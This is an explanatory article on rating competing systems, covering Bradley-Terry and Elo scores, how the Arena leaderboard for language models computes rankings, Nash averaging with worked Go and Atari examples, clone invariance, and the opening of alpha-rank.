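# Nash averaging, alpha-rank and meta-game evaluation of language models

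## What a pairwise leaderboard score assumes

Nash averaging, alpha-rank and meta-game evaluation are methods for rating competing systems from the results of their contests with one another. Researchers developed them in the late 2010s for programs that play games such as Go, and have since applied them to large language models. The methods treat the table of results as a game (the meta-game) in which each move is a choice of one system, and they rate each system by how it stands in a solution of that game.

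A leaderboard typically gives each model a single score, and readers compare two scores to see which model is stronger and by how much. This works only if strength is transitive across the whole field, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A also tends to beat C, which may not be true.

### From votes to a table of results

The best-known leaderboard for language models is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

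The table below shows votes sorted by pair for a three-model example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023). Each entry is the share of contests that the row model wins against the column model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 90% |
| B | 45% | – | 52% |
| C | 10% | 48% | – |

The models in the table make up the population, or pool. Subtracting one half from every entry gives a payoff matrix, in which A's payoff is +0.05 against B and +0.40 against C. Another common choice is the log-odds of winning, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a win to the chance of a loss. On that scale A has 0.20 against B and 2.20 against C, and B has 0.08 against C. Either way, an even match is worth zero and what one model gains the other loses, so the matrix is antisymmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its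 mirror image across the diagonal.

### One number per model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces the table with one score s for each model. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The log-odds that model i beats model j equal the difference between their scores, sᵢ − sⱼ. The fitted scores are those that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst has to choose a reference point. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) sets one reference model's score to zero. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, multiplies the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and centres them on 1000. On this scale, a gap of 400 points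 means odds of ten to one, and a gap of about 35 points means a 55% win rate.

Since (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) = s_A − s_C, log-odds add along any chain of models, and odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each match, so A must have odds of 49 to 9 against C, a win rate of 84%, even if A and C have never been compared. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls this the product rule and treats it as what a single score per model implies.

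Elo, the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess, uses the same formula but updates the scores after every game. A player's new rating is the old one plus a step size, typically 16 or 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of winning. A player rated 1200 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1400, and with a step size of 32 gains about 24 points for a win. Because the step size never shrinks, the ratings keep fluctuating. This helps them track a chess player who improves over the years, but for a language model whose weights don't change, the fluctuation is mostly noise, so a leaderboard does better to fit all the votes at once.

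*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Nash averaging, shows that when every pair counts equally, Elo ratings stop changing once each player's predicted wins, added up over all opponents, equal its actual wins. The ratings depend only on these totals, so many different tables of pairwise results lead to the same ratings.

### How Arena computes its scores

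Arena still uses Bradley-Terry in late 2026. In its FAQ, Arena cites the method's long record with paired comparisons, its efficiency and how easily variables can be added. Ties count as half a win for each side, as Bakshi and colleagues note. Arena has added many variables to the basic method. Its "style-controlled" rankings, for example, also account for differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, so that a model earns less credit for formatting alone.

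Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists other changes. Since July 2025 the fit has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. Those votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a regression term for each bias. In August 2025, by contrast, Arena simplified the search leaderboard to plain Bradley-Terry while it studied how style affects search answers.

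LMArena's public code, *Arena-Rank*, consists of the Bradley-Terry model, an extension for contextual features such as style, the reweighting, and a formula for confidence intervals. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the board. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the changelog, lists no change to the Bradley-Terry fit from 4 November to 3 December. It lists a rescaling of the index for AI agents, but that index is based on behaviour such as tool use and task completion, not only on votes.

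These additions don't change the main assumption. The extra terms shift the odds of a particular battle according to its length, layout or setting. When those are equal, the log-odds are still the difference of two scores, so they add along every chain of models.

The scores at the top are also close together. In IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the week to 18 October, Gemini 4 Argon led the overall board with 1525 points, Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 1507, and the model in thirtieth place had 1476. By the formula, the leader should win about 53% of its contests with the runner-up and 57% with the thirtieth. Arena therefore prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, the range of places that the confidence intervals allow. With margins of 9 and 8 points the leader's interval just clears the runner-up's, while Claude Opus 5.5 could belong anywhere from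 second place to ninth or lower. At such distances a departure from the product rule of a few percentage points is as large as the differences that the board reports. (So is a little bad data: Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change the top model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by reversing three of them.)

### Additive, transitive and cyclic results

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game in which one rating per player fails to predict the results. Rock always beats scissors, scissors always beats paper, and paper always beats rock. Each wins one of its two match-ups, so all three get the same rating. Equal ratings imply a 50% chance of winning for each side in all three matches, even though every outcome is certain.

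People often discuss this failure as if results either fit Bradley-Terry or contain cycles. There is a good deal of room in between.

Results are *additive* when the log-odds add along every chain. Bradley-Terry then reproduces every entry of the table.

Results are *transitive* if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C, so that the models can be ranked in a single order. Additive results are always transitive, but the reverse does not hold. The results for A, B and C in the table above are transitive but far from additive. If they were additive, multiplying the odds of A over B by those of B over C would give the odds of A over C. That comes to about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% win rate, but the actual rate is 90%. Bakshi and colleagues report a milder case from Arena, where Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the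 two models' results against the same other opponents implied 60.3%. Both figures favor the larger model, but the implied one understates its margin.

Results are *intransitive* when they contain a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. No order of any kind fits them.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Bradley-Terry can rank a player below one it usually beats, even when the players have a consistent order. In its example, player A narrowly beats both B and C, and B beats C by a wide margin. If A wins 55% of its games against each opponent and B wins 95% against C, A's win rates sum to 1.10 and B's to 1.40. When every pair counts equally, Bradley-Terry orders players by these sums, so B ranks first, about 77 points ahead of A. The ratings then give B a 61% chance of beating A, although it wins only 45%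 of their games. This happens because beating a weak opponent by a wide margin raises a player's score more than beating everyone narrowly. Whether that is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. A user who cares about average results might well prefer B, but a higher score does not necessarily mean that a player would win head to head.

### Splitting the table into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues use combinatorial Hodge theory to measure exactly how far a table departs from additivity. Each model's rating rᵢ is the average of row i in the matrix of log-odds, counting the zero on the diagonal. The differences rᵢ − rⱼ form the *transitive part* of the matrix. The remainder after subtracting them is the *cyclic part*, and each of its rows averages zero.

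For the models A, B and C the row averages are 0.80, −0.04 and −0.76.

| Match | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.64 |
| B against C | 0.08 | 0.72 | −0.64 |
| C against A | −2.20 | −1.56 | −0.64 |

The Elo fit leaves the same residual, −0.64, in each match around the loop: A against B, B against C, and C against A. The three residuals add up to −1.92, which is also the sum of the original log-odds around the triple. Elo ratings can reproduce the whole table exactly if and only if the log-odds around every triple of models sum to zero. With real votes, the practical test is whether the sums differ from zero by more than chance would explain.

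"Cyclic part" is a slightly treacherous name. The table of A, B and C has a large cyclic part and no cycle in it. A cycle of actual wins appears only when the cyclic part is strong enough to overturn the transitive part in some matches. In a softened rock-paper-scissors, where each winning move wins 90% of the time, all the row averages are zero and the cyclic part is everything. (With certain wins the log-odds are infinite, and the split needs some such softening.)

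Row averages and fitted ratings agree when the results are additive, but can differ otherwise. In the example above, both put A's chance of beating C below 90%. The row averages give 83%, and the Bradley-Terry fit, which balances totals of probabilities instead of log-odds, gives 78%.

Balduzzi and colleagues took published results for eight Go programs and examined three that form a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a value network (which estimates who is winning), a version with a policy network (which proposes moves), and an older program, Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings put the policy version first, the value version second and Zen last, so the higher-rated program lost more often than it won in two of the three pairings.

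Balduzzi and colleagues first tried to fix this with *multidimensional Elo*, which keeps each player's rating and adds a short list of numbers that approximate the cyclic part. In the simplest version, player i has a rating rᵢ and two extra numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and the log-odds against player j become rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. This predicted the right favourite in all three matches, and over the eight programs it cut the distance between the predicted and observed tables from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the method fits three numbers per program instead of one to only 28 pairs. More seriously, as Lanctot and colleagues point out, anyone can still shift these ratings by adding copies of a player.

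### Clones

A *clone* is a copy of a model already in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues also use the word for players that perform similarly but not identically. Adding a clone of B shouldn't change the ratings of A or C, because it gives no new information about them. A rating method has *clone invariance* if adding an exact copy changes no rating.

Adding a duplicate player can change Elo ratings even though the way the players match up stays the same. If scissors is entered twice in rock-paper-scissors, rock beats two of its three opponents and paper loses to two of its three. Elo sets ratings so that each player's predicted wins equal its actual wins, which here puts rock about 183 points above paper. That gap predicts a 74% chance that rock beats paper, a match rock always loses.

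The effect also occurs without a cycle. In the earlier example of A, B and C, A beats C 90% of the time, but the ratings fitted with one copy of each predict 78%. When Lanctot and colleagues added copies until there were ten of B, the Elo prediction for A against C dropped to 63.1%. (Solving the balance condition exactly gives 62%.) Ten of the eleven opponents that A and C each face are then copies of B, so those matches dominate their totals. Both play B nearly even, so the ratings have to place A, C and the Bs close together, and the one lopsided result has little effect. As the number of copies grows, the prediction falls towards 57%, the figure that the product rule gives from the two close matches alone.

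If the results were additive, clones would not change the scores, because one set of scores would fit every pair perfectly, however often each pair counted. Clones distort the scores only when Bradley-Terry already fits some pairs badly, because adding clones gives some of those errors more weight in the fit.

Leaderboards for language models include many near-copies. Seven of the ten highest entries on Arena's overall board in that October week were Claude models from Anthropic, and two of those models appeared twice, at different settings. Bakshi and colleagues found that answers from two versions of one model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more similar in wording than those from an average pair. Arena's reweighting corrects for battles that occur too often or too rarely, but not for near-copies, because a near-copy under its own name still counts as a separate model with a full set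 of opponents. How much the copies distort real scores depends on how far the real results are from additive.

### Games, mixtures and equilibria

The alternative to a single scale is to ask which models two people would pick if each had to choose one to represent them and wanted to win. This is a question from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors is a small enough game to illustrate the concepts it requires.

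Two players each choose a move at the same time. A win scores +½, a loss −½ and a tie 0, so a player's average score is its win rate minus one half, with a tie counted as half a win. Whatever one player gains the other loses, which makes this a *two-player zero-sum game*. A player may stick to one move or use a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing a move at random with set probabilities.

Someone who always plays rock loses ½ per round to an opponent who always plays paper. That ½ is the strategy's *exploitability*, the most that any available opponent can gain against it. Playing a mix of moves lowers it. If the player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best reply, but it gains ½ × ½ against rock and loses ½ × ¼ against scissors, for a net gain of ⅛. If the player chooses each move a third of the time, every reply gains zero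 on average.

When both players choose each of the three moves with probability one third, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with this property is a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also has the best worst-case expected payoff, and a computer can find one quickly by linear programming. The *support* of an equilibrium is the set of moves it gives a probability above zero. Here the support contains all three moves, but it would exclude a fourth move that lost to all the others.

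A game's payoffs can come from measured results instead of its rules. For the three Go programs, the equilibrium puts ⅝ on the value version of AlphaGo, ¼ on Zen and ⅛ on the policy version. No reply beats this mixture. The policy version, for instance, loses 0.2 × ⅝ to the value version and wins 0.5 × ¼ from Zen, so it breaks even. Elo ranked the policy version first of the three, largely because it won every game against Zen. The equilibrium gives it the least weight because an opponent who expects it can choose the value version, which beats it.

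Among the models A, B and C, A beats both of the others, so both players should always pick A, and the support is A alone. B nearly ties with A and C loses to A badly, but both get zero probability. Copies of B also get zero, so adding them doesn't change the equilibrium. The equilibrium therefore avoids the clone problem, but it also loses most of the information about which model is second best. Nash averaging recovers part of that information by scoring every model, including those outside the support, on its expected result against the equilibrium mixture.

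## How Nash averaging works

Nash averaging scores each model by its average result, weighting each opponent by its share of the equilibrium. Marris, Liu and colleagues note in *Deviation Ratings* (2025) that voting theorists already knew this equilibrium as the maximal lottery when Balduzzi and colleagues introduced the method.

### From the payoff matrix to a rating

The calculation starts from the payoff matrix **A**, whose entry **A**ᵢⱼ is model i's payoff against model j. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds for the entries, but win rates minus one half also work.

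Two imaginary players then each choose a mixture of models from the pool. If the first player uses the mixture p and the second uses q, the first player's expected payoff is

pᵀ**A**q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ **A**ᵢⱼ qⱼ

and the second player loses the same amount. Both players choose from the same models and read their payoffs from the same table, so a player who copies the opponent's mixture always breaks even on average. Neither player can therefore guarantee more than zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some mixture does guarantee zero, and such mixtures are the equilibrium strategies.

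To check whether a mixture p is one of them, it is enough to try each single model against it, because a mixture's payoff is only an average of its models' payoffs. The test is that no model makes a profit:

Σⱼ **A**ᵢⱼ pⱼ ≤ 0 for every model i, or **A**p ≤ 0 for short.

(The appendix by Balduzzi and colleagues prints this inequality backwards. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) gives the same condition for votes with the right sign.)

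After the analyst chooses an equilibrium mixture p\*, model i's Nash average is Σⱼ **A**ᵢⱼ p\*ⱼ, its expected payoff against a model drawn at random from p\*. The full list of ratings is **A**p\*. No rating can be above zero, and the best models in the pool get zero.

If model X does at least as well as model Y against every opponent, X's rating is at least as high as Y's, because both ratings are averages that use the same opponent weights.

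### How to find p\*, and why there is only one

Linear programming can find a mixture p that meets the conditions because they are all linear: the probabilities can't be negative, they add up to one, and no model has a positive average score against the mixture. OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source games library, includes an implementation of Nash averaging, according to its *Available algorithms* page.

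In most cases only one mixture satisfies the conditions. For elections, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that sets of votes with more than one equilibrium are negligibly rare. There is always exactly one equilibrium if the number of voters is odd and each voter ranks all the candidates. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) also uses this result. Arena's voters compare only two models at a time, so the odd-number rule doesn't apply, but having more than one equilibrium still requires an exact coincidence in the results. In the simplest case, two models draw with each other and beat all the others, so any mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

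In such cases, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one model has all the probability and highest when all models have equal shares, so this rule picks the most evenly spread equilibrium. It gives each of the two models that draw a probability of one half.

The rule always gives a single answer. Suppose two different equilibria shared the highest entropy. Their midpoint would also be an equilibrium, because the equilibrium conditions are linear. But entropy is strictly concave, so the midpoint would have more entropy than either of them, contradicting the assumption that theirs was the highest.

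Finding the maximum-entropy equilibrium is a convex optimization problem with a unique solution. It takes more than a linear program because entropy is not linear.

### Payoff ratings and mass ratings

The calculation gives each model's expected payoff against p\* and its own share of p\*. In *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) call the first a payoff rating and the second a mass rating. They prove that the payoff rating equals the Nash average when the equilibrium is the maximum-entropy one. Balduzzi and colleagues report both numbers, but use "Nash average" to mean the payoff.

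The payoff rating can't distinguish between models in the support. Each player's expected payoff in equilibrium is zero, and this payoff is the average of the models' ratings, weighted by their shares. No rating is positive, so a negative rating for any model with a positive share would make the average negative. Every model in the support therefore has a rating of exactly zero, whether its share is 60% or 1%.

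Marris, Lanctot and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They argue that models in a cycle have no natural order, so a rating should group them together. That is convincing for rock-paper-scissors, but less so for a user who wants to know which of five tied models to deploy. The shares are a poor way to break the tie because they do not measure strength in any ordinary sense, as the Go programs show.

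### The Go programs

The table shows the cycle between the value version of AlphaGo, the policy version and Zen, with payoffs as win rates minus one half.

| Program | vs value version | vs policy version | vs Zen | Average win rate | Share of p\* | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | – | +0.2 | −0.1 | 55% | 0.625 | 0 |
| Policy version | −0.2 | – | +0.5 | 65% | 0.125 | 0 |
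| Zen | +0.1 | −0.5 | – | 30% | 0.25 | 0 |

In a three-way cycle, all three programs must be in the support, because one of the three always beats any mixture of only two. Each program must therefore break even against the mixture, and this condition determines the shares. The value version gains 0.2 against the policy version and loses 0.1 to Zen, so it breaks even if Zen's share is twice the policy version's. The policy version loses 0.2 to the value version and gains 0.5 against Zen, so it breaks even if the value version's share is two and a half times Zen's. The shares of the value version, the policy version and Zen are therefore in the ratio 5 : 1 : 2.

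Plain averaging ranks the policy version first with 65%, compared with 30% for Zen. Nash averaging rates them equally, and Zen has a larger share of the Nash equilibrium than the policy version.

In any cycle of three programs, each program's share is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the *other two*. The value version has the largest share because the policy version beats Zen so heavily. Only Zen beats the value version, and a player who picks Zen is certain to lose if the opponent picks the policy version. So the value version is a fairly safe choice, even though its own results are unremarkable.

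The three-way tie also depends on which programs are in the pool. The full AlphaGo combined both networks with rollouts, which are fast simulated games. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), which had reported the cycle earlier from the same data, found that the full version beat every other program in the set. If the full version joins the pool, the equilibrium gives it the entire share and the other three zero. Those three then differ only in how badly each loses to the full version.

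### Log-odds or win rates

The table uses win rates because the policy version never lost to Zen, which makes its log-odds of winning infinite.

An analyst who wants to keep log-odds must replace 100% with a smaller number. With 99%, the shares of the value version, the policy version and Zen are 0.79, 0.07 and 0.14; with 99.9%, they are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. Telling 99% from 99.9% would take hundreds of games, yet the choice visibly shifts the equilibrium. On the win-rate scale, the same replacements have little effect, and even with 99% the shares are still 0.62, 0.13 and 0.25. All three ratings remain zero on either scale, but models outside the support would get different ratings.

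The choice of scale is therefore part of the method, and clone invariance doesn't determine it. Brandl and Brandt give the example of cubing every majority margin before solving the game. The resulting method is still clone-invariant, but it no longer satisfies *population-consistency*, which requires that if two groups of voters each arrive at the same mixture, the combined group does too.

One argument for using win rates instead of log-odds is that merging two equally large sets of votes averages their win rates, so a mixture that no model could beat in either set remains unbeatable. Log-odds don't average this way, and merging can change the equilibrium even when both sets agreed on it. However, log-odds relate more directly to Bradley-Terry scores.

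### When one model beats all the others

When one model usually beats each of the others, the Nash equilibrium puts all its probability on that model, so every other model's rating is its result against that model.

For additive results on the log-odds scale, this loses nothing. If the payoff of i against j is sᵢ − sⱼ, the rating of model i is its score minus the top model's score. Nash averaging returns the Bradley-Terry scores with the zero point moved to the leader. The ratings keep every gap between models, and only the shares discard the order below first place. (If several models tie for the top score, they divide the probability equally.)

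Match results can be transitive without being additive, as in the AlphaGo data of Tuyls and colleagues. The full AlphaGo won 95% of its games against a version without the value network and 99% against a version without rollouts. The version without the value network won 61% of its games against the version without rollouts. Nash averaging rates the three programs 0, −0.45 and −0.49 on the win-rate scale. The order is sensible, but the last two ratings are close because both programs lose nearly all their games against the full AlphaGo.

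Bertrand and colleagues' example, in which Bradley-Terry ranks B above A although A usually beats B, is more awkward. Nash averaging puts A first, as one might want, but it gives B and C the same rating, −0.05, because each wins 45% of its games against A. B's 95% win rate against C has no effect. This may not matter to someone who mainly wants to know which model is strongest, but the ratings are useless for choosing between the second and third models.

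### Why copies don't matter

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate clone invariance with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6, or a 99% chance of winning. The equilibrium gives each model a weight of one third, and every rating is zero. If C enters twice, the weights become one third for A, one third for B and one sixth for each copy of C. The ratings stay at zero, whereas a plain average of log-odds would move A to −1.15 and B to +1.15.

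The proof has two steps.

First, dividing C's probability between the two copies, in any proportion, turns an equilibrium of the original game into an equilibrium of the larger game. The copies have identical results against every model, so each model's expected payoff against the mixture stays the same, and switching to any single model still gains nothing.

Second, by the same reasoning, adding the two copies' probabilities together in any equilibrium of the larger game gives an equilibrium of the original game with the same payoffs.

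Every equilibrium of the larger game therefore gives the same ratings as some equilibrium of the smaller one. If the smaller game has only one equilibrium, the ratings can't change, and the entropy rule only splits the copies' joint share equally among them.

The published proof stops after these two steps and does not address games with several equilibria, where adding a copy can change which equilibrium has the highest entropy. Suppose X and Y draw with each other, X beats Z 90% of the time, and Y beats Z 60% of the time. The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives X and Y one half each, so Z's rating is −(0.4 + 0.1)/2 = −0.25. If Y is entered twice, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives one third each to X and the two copies of Y. Z's rating then rises to −(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = −0.20, although the method was designed to prevent a copy of an opponent from having this effect.

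Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that this happens because entropy counts each copy as a separate option. If a player has two different options and the second comes in b copies, the most even spread gives the second option b/(1+b) of the probability instead of one half. They still describe clone invariance as guaranteed for two-player zero-sum games, though strictly that requires a unique equilibrium or a rule that treats the copies as one option. In practice this matters little, because the problem arises only when there is an exact tie, and an analyst can prevent it for exact copies by merging identical rows beforehand.

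Near-copies are a more practical concern. Suppose that C₁ and C₂ get the same results against A and B, but C₁ beats C₂ 51% of the time. That one-point edge changes their shares from one sixth each to one third for C₁ and zero for C₂. Yet on the win-rate scale, C₂'s rating falls only from zero to about −0.003, and the ratings of A and B don't change. This is a strong reason to prefer payoff ratings to shares for a pool with many versions of the same language model, where a low share may mean that a model is weak or only that a close relative is slightly better.

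### A small change can move a rating a long way

The payoff ratings have a different weakness, and Balduzzi and colleagues themselves give an example. They take a pure cycle **C** of three models and add a small multiple e of an additive table **T** in which the first model is best and the third is worst. In the combined table **C** + e**T**, the first model has log-odds of 1 + e against the second, the second has 1 + e against the third, and the third has 1 − 2e against the first.

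As e grows, the third model's advantage over the first shrinks, and it disappears at e = ½. Below that value, the three models form a cycle with equilibrium shares of (1 + e)/3, (1 − 2e)/3 and (1 + e)/3, and all are rated zero. Above it, the first model beats both of the others and has an equilibrium share of 1.

| Model | Plain average, e = 0.49 | Share | Nash average | Plain average, e = 0.51 | Share | Nash average |
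|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.497 | 0 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |
| Third | −0.49 | 0.497 | 0 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.02 |

Between the two halves of the table, the third model's chance of beating the first falls from 50.5% to 49.5%, and the other two win rates change by about 0.3 points. The plain averages hardly change, but under Nash averaging the second model drops from a tie for first place to last, with a rating equivalent to an 18% chance of winning.

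The second model's rating collapses even though its own results barely change. It does badly against the first model and well against the third, and these results cancel out as long as the equilibrium gives the first and third models equal weight. Once the third model no longer beats the first, players have no reason to choose it, so it drops out of the equilibrium. The second model's wins against the third, the only opponent it could beat, then no longer count toward its rating.

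The shares also jump, but for different models. The first model's share doubles and the third's drops from one half to zero, while the second's falls smoothly to zero.

The method satisfies a weaker form of continuity. If every entry in the measured table is within δ of its true value, then no model can gain more than δ against the measured equilibrium in the true game. This is because no model gains anything against that equilibrium in the measured table, and changing every payoff by at most δ changes their average by at most δ. Tuyls and colleagues had proved a bound of 2δ for games in general, and Balduzzi and colleagues halve it for antisymmetric tables. A small error therefore leaves the mixture nearly unbeatable, but the guarantee doesn't cover the ratings of individual models, which a leaderboard would publish. Smoother versions of the equilibrium exist, but Balduzzi and colleagues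 note that they are not clone-invariant.

### Rating models on tasks

Most benchmarks give every model the same tasks and score it on each one, instead of having models compete head-to-head. Balduzzi and colleagues extend Nash averaging to these benchmarks by treating the tasks as players too.

Let **S** be the table of scores, with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Balduzzi and colleagues build a larger antisymmetric matrix with **S** in one corner and its negative transpose in the opposite corner. Each of two players chooses a mixture of agents and a mixture of tasks. A player gains what its agents score on the opponent's tasks and loses what the opponent's agents score on its own tasks. The gain and the loss depend on separate choices, so the problem reduces to a simpler game in which one player picks agents to make the score high and the other picks tasks to make it low.

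An agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks. A task's difficulty is the negative of the average score that the equilibrium mixture of agents achieves on it. If each score is the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty, the equilibrium puts all its probability on the most skilled agent and the hardest task.

A small example from Balduzzi and colleagues shows why one might want this. Agents P, Q and R take three tasks, and then someone adds task 3b, a minor variant of task 3. (The last column gives the equilibrium ratings for the same scores.)

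| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3b | Average of first three | Average of all four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| Q | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
| R | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 | 85.06 |

Adding task 3b reverses the order on a plain average from P, Q, R to R, Q, P, but leaves the Nash averages unchanged. The equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3, and a mixture of 61% P and 39% R scores 85.06 on each of them. The same mixture scores 85.27 on task 3b, so the player choosing tasks, who wants low scores, has no reason to pick it. The proof doesn't cover this case because task 3b is not an exact copy of task 3, but the result still holds here.

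Q scores 85 on each of the original tasks, while P can fall to 76 and R to 74. If a user had to pick one agent and an adversary then picked the task, Q would be the safest choice by a wide margin. Nash averaging still ranks Q last, though only by 0.06, because the agent player can mix agents, and a mixture of two specialists does slightly better than Q, the generalist. A customer who will use a single model for everything can't do this.

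### The Atari study

In 2018 Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari video games then used as a standard test for learning programs. They collected published scores for 20 agents on 54 games. Most of the agents were variants of the deep Q-network (a neural network trained to estimate the value of each move), but they also included a human player and a baseline that acted at random. Because the games award points on very different scales, they rescaled each game's scores to between 0 and 1. They used an ordinary linear-programming solver to find an equilibrium. They did not compute the maximum-entropy equilibrium, but suggested an algorithm that they thought should find it.

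Five agents and five games held all the probability. The human had the largest probability of the five agents, 0.328, and all five tied for first with a rating of 0.354. On a plain average over all 54 games, the human came eighth with 0.470, far behind the leading program's 0.755.

Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans on Atari, and that they had looked better than they were because the collection contained too many games that suited them. The five games in the equilibrium partly support this. Two of them were *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, on which the average agent achieved only 7% and 8% of the possible range. A mixture of agents chosen to do well on hard games needs to include the human for games like these.

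However, the tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every agent in the support automatically ties for first. An agent can enter the support by being much better than the rest on a few games that the others find difficult. The human's rating depends entirely on five of the 54 games, with weights from 5% to 32%. One agent came second to last on the plain average, with 0.122, but sixth on the Nash average, with 0.314. It probably wasn't nearly as good at Atari as the best agents, and just happened to do well on one or two of the heavily weighted games.

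The study shows the benefit of clone invariance in realistic data. The scores came from several papers, so some agents appeared more than once. These duplicates would have extra influence on each game's estimated difficulty in a plain average over agents, but not when agents are weighted by the equilibrium.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged that a narrow pool gives a narrow result, because the equilibrium weights tasks based on the agents in the pool and agents based on the tasks. If no agent in the pool can exploit the difference between two tasks, the method treats them as the same, even if they would be very different for a better agent. The researchers therefore recommended the method for varied collections of agents and tasks.

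Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged that Nash averaging sets the task weights itself and that users may have good reasons to disagree with them. For example, a company that needs a model for customer service has no obvious reason to accept weights derived from a contest over the hardest puzzles. They also called Nash "a harsh master" because it assumes an adversary who picks the tasks. Lanctot and colleagues later objected that this can leave agents rated on only a few tasks when data on many more are available.

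## How alpha-rank works

Nash averaging assumes an adversary who knows the pool and picks the best reply to it. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou et al., 2019) replaced the adversary with a simple evolutionary process. Everyone in a population uses the same model, now and then someone tries another, and the better of the two usually spreads. A model's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. This makes alpha-rank a mass rating, although the mass doesn't come from a Nash equilibrium.

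### One mutant in a uniform population

Suppose that m players all use the policy version of AlphaGo, and then one of them switches to the value version. In the language of the model, that player is a mutant and the others are residents. At each step the process picks two players at random, and the first may copy the second. The chance that a player using program X copies a player using program Y is

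1 / (1 + e^(−α(f_Y − f_X)))

where f_X and f_Y are the payoffs that the two programs get against each other. The parameter α, which gives the method its name, is the strength of selection. At α = 0, copying is a coin toss. At large α, players nearly always copy a better program and almost never copy a worse one.

Let Δ be the mutant's payoff against the resident minus the resident's payoff against the mutant. With payoffs as win rates minus one half, the value version gets +0.2 against the policy version and the policy version gets −0.2, so Δ is 0.4. However many mutants there are at the moment, the chance that their number falls by one, divided by the chance that it rises by one, is e^(−αΔ). The number of mutants therefore moves like the chips of a gambler who plays at fixed odds, starts with one chip, and stops at either zero or m. The solution to that old problem gives the *fixation probability*,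 the chance that a single mutant takes over the whole population:

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

If Δ is zero, the chance is 1/m, because no player has any advantage over the others.

Omidshafiei and colleagues use a population size of m = 50 in their examples. With α = 1, a value-version mutant then has a 33% chance of taking over a population of policy-version players, compared with 2% for a mutant with no advantage. A policy-version mutant among value-version players has a chance of about one in a billion.

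### From takeovers to scores

Omidshafiei and colleagues assume that mutants are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. The whole population therefore uses the same model nearly all the time. The sequence of these models is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next model depends only on the current one. If there are n models, each of the n − 1 not in use is equally likely to supply the next mutant, so the population moves from model i to model j with probability ρᵢⱼ/(n − 1).

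At any finite α, even a losing mutant has some chance of taking over, so the population can get from any model to any other. A Markov chain with this property has exactly one *stationary distribution*, in which the flow into each state equals the flow out of it. This distribution gives the share of time the population spends at each model in the long run, and alpha-rank uses those shares as the models' scores.

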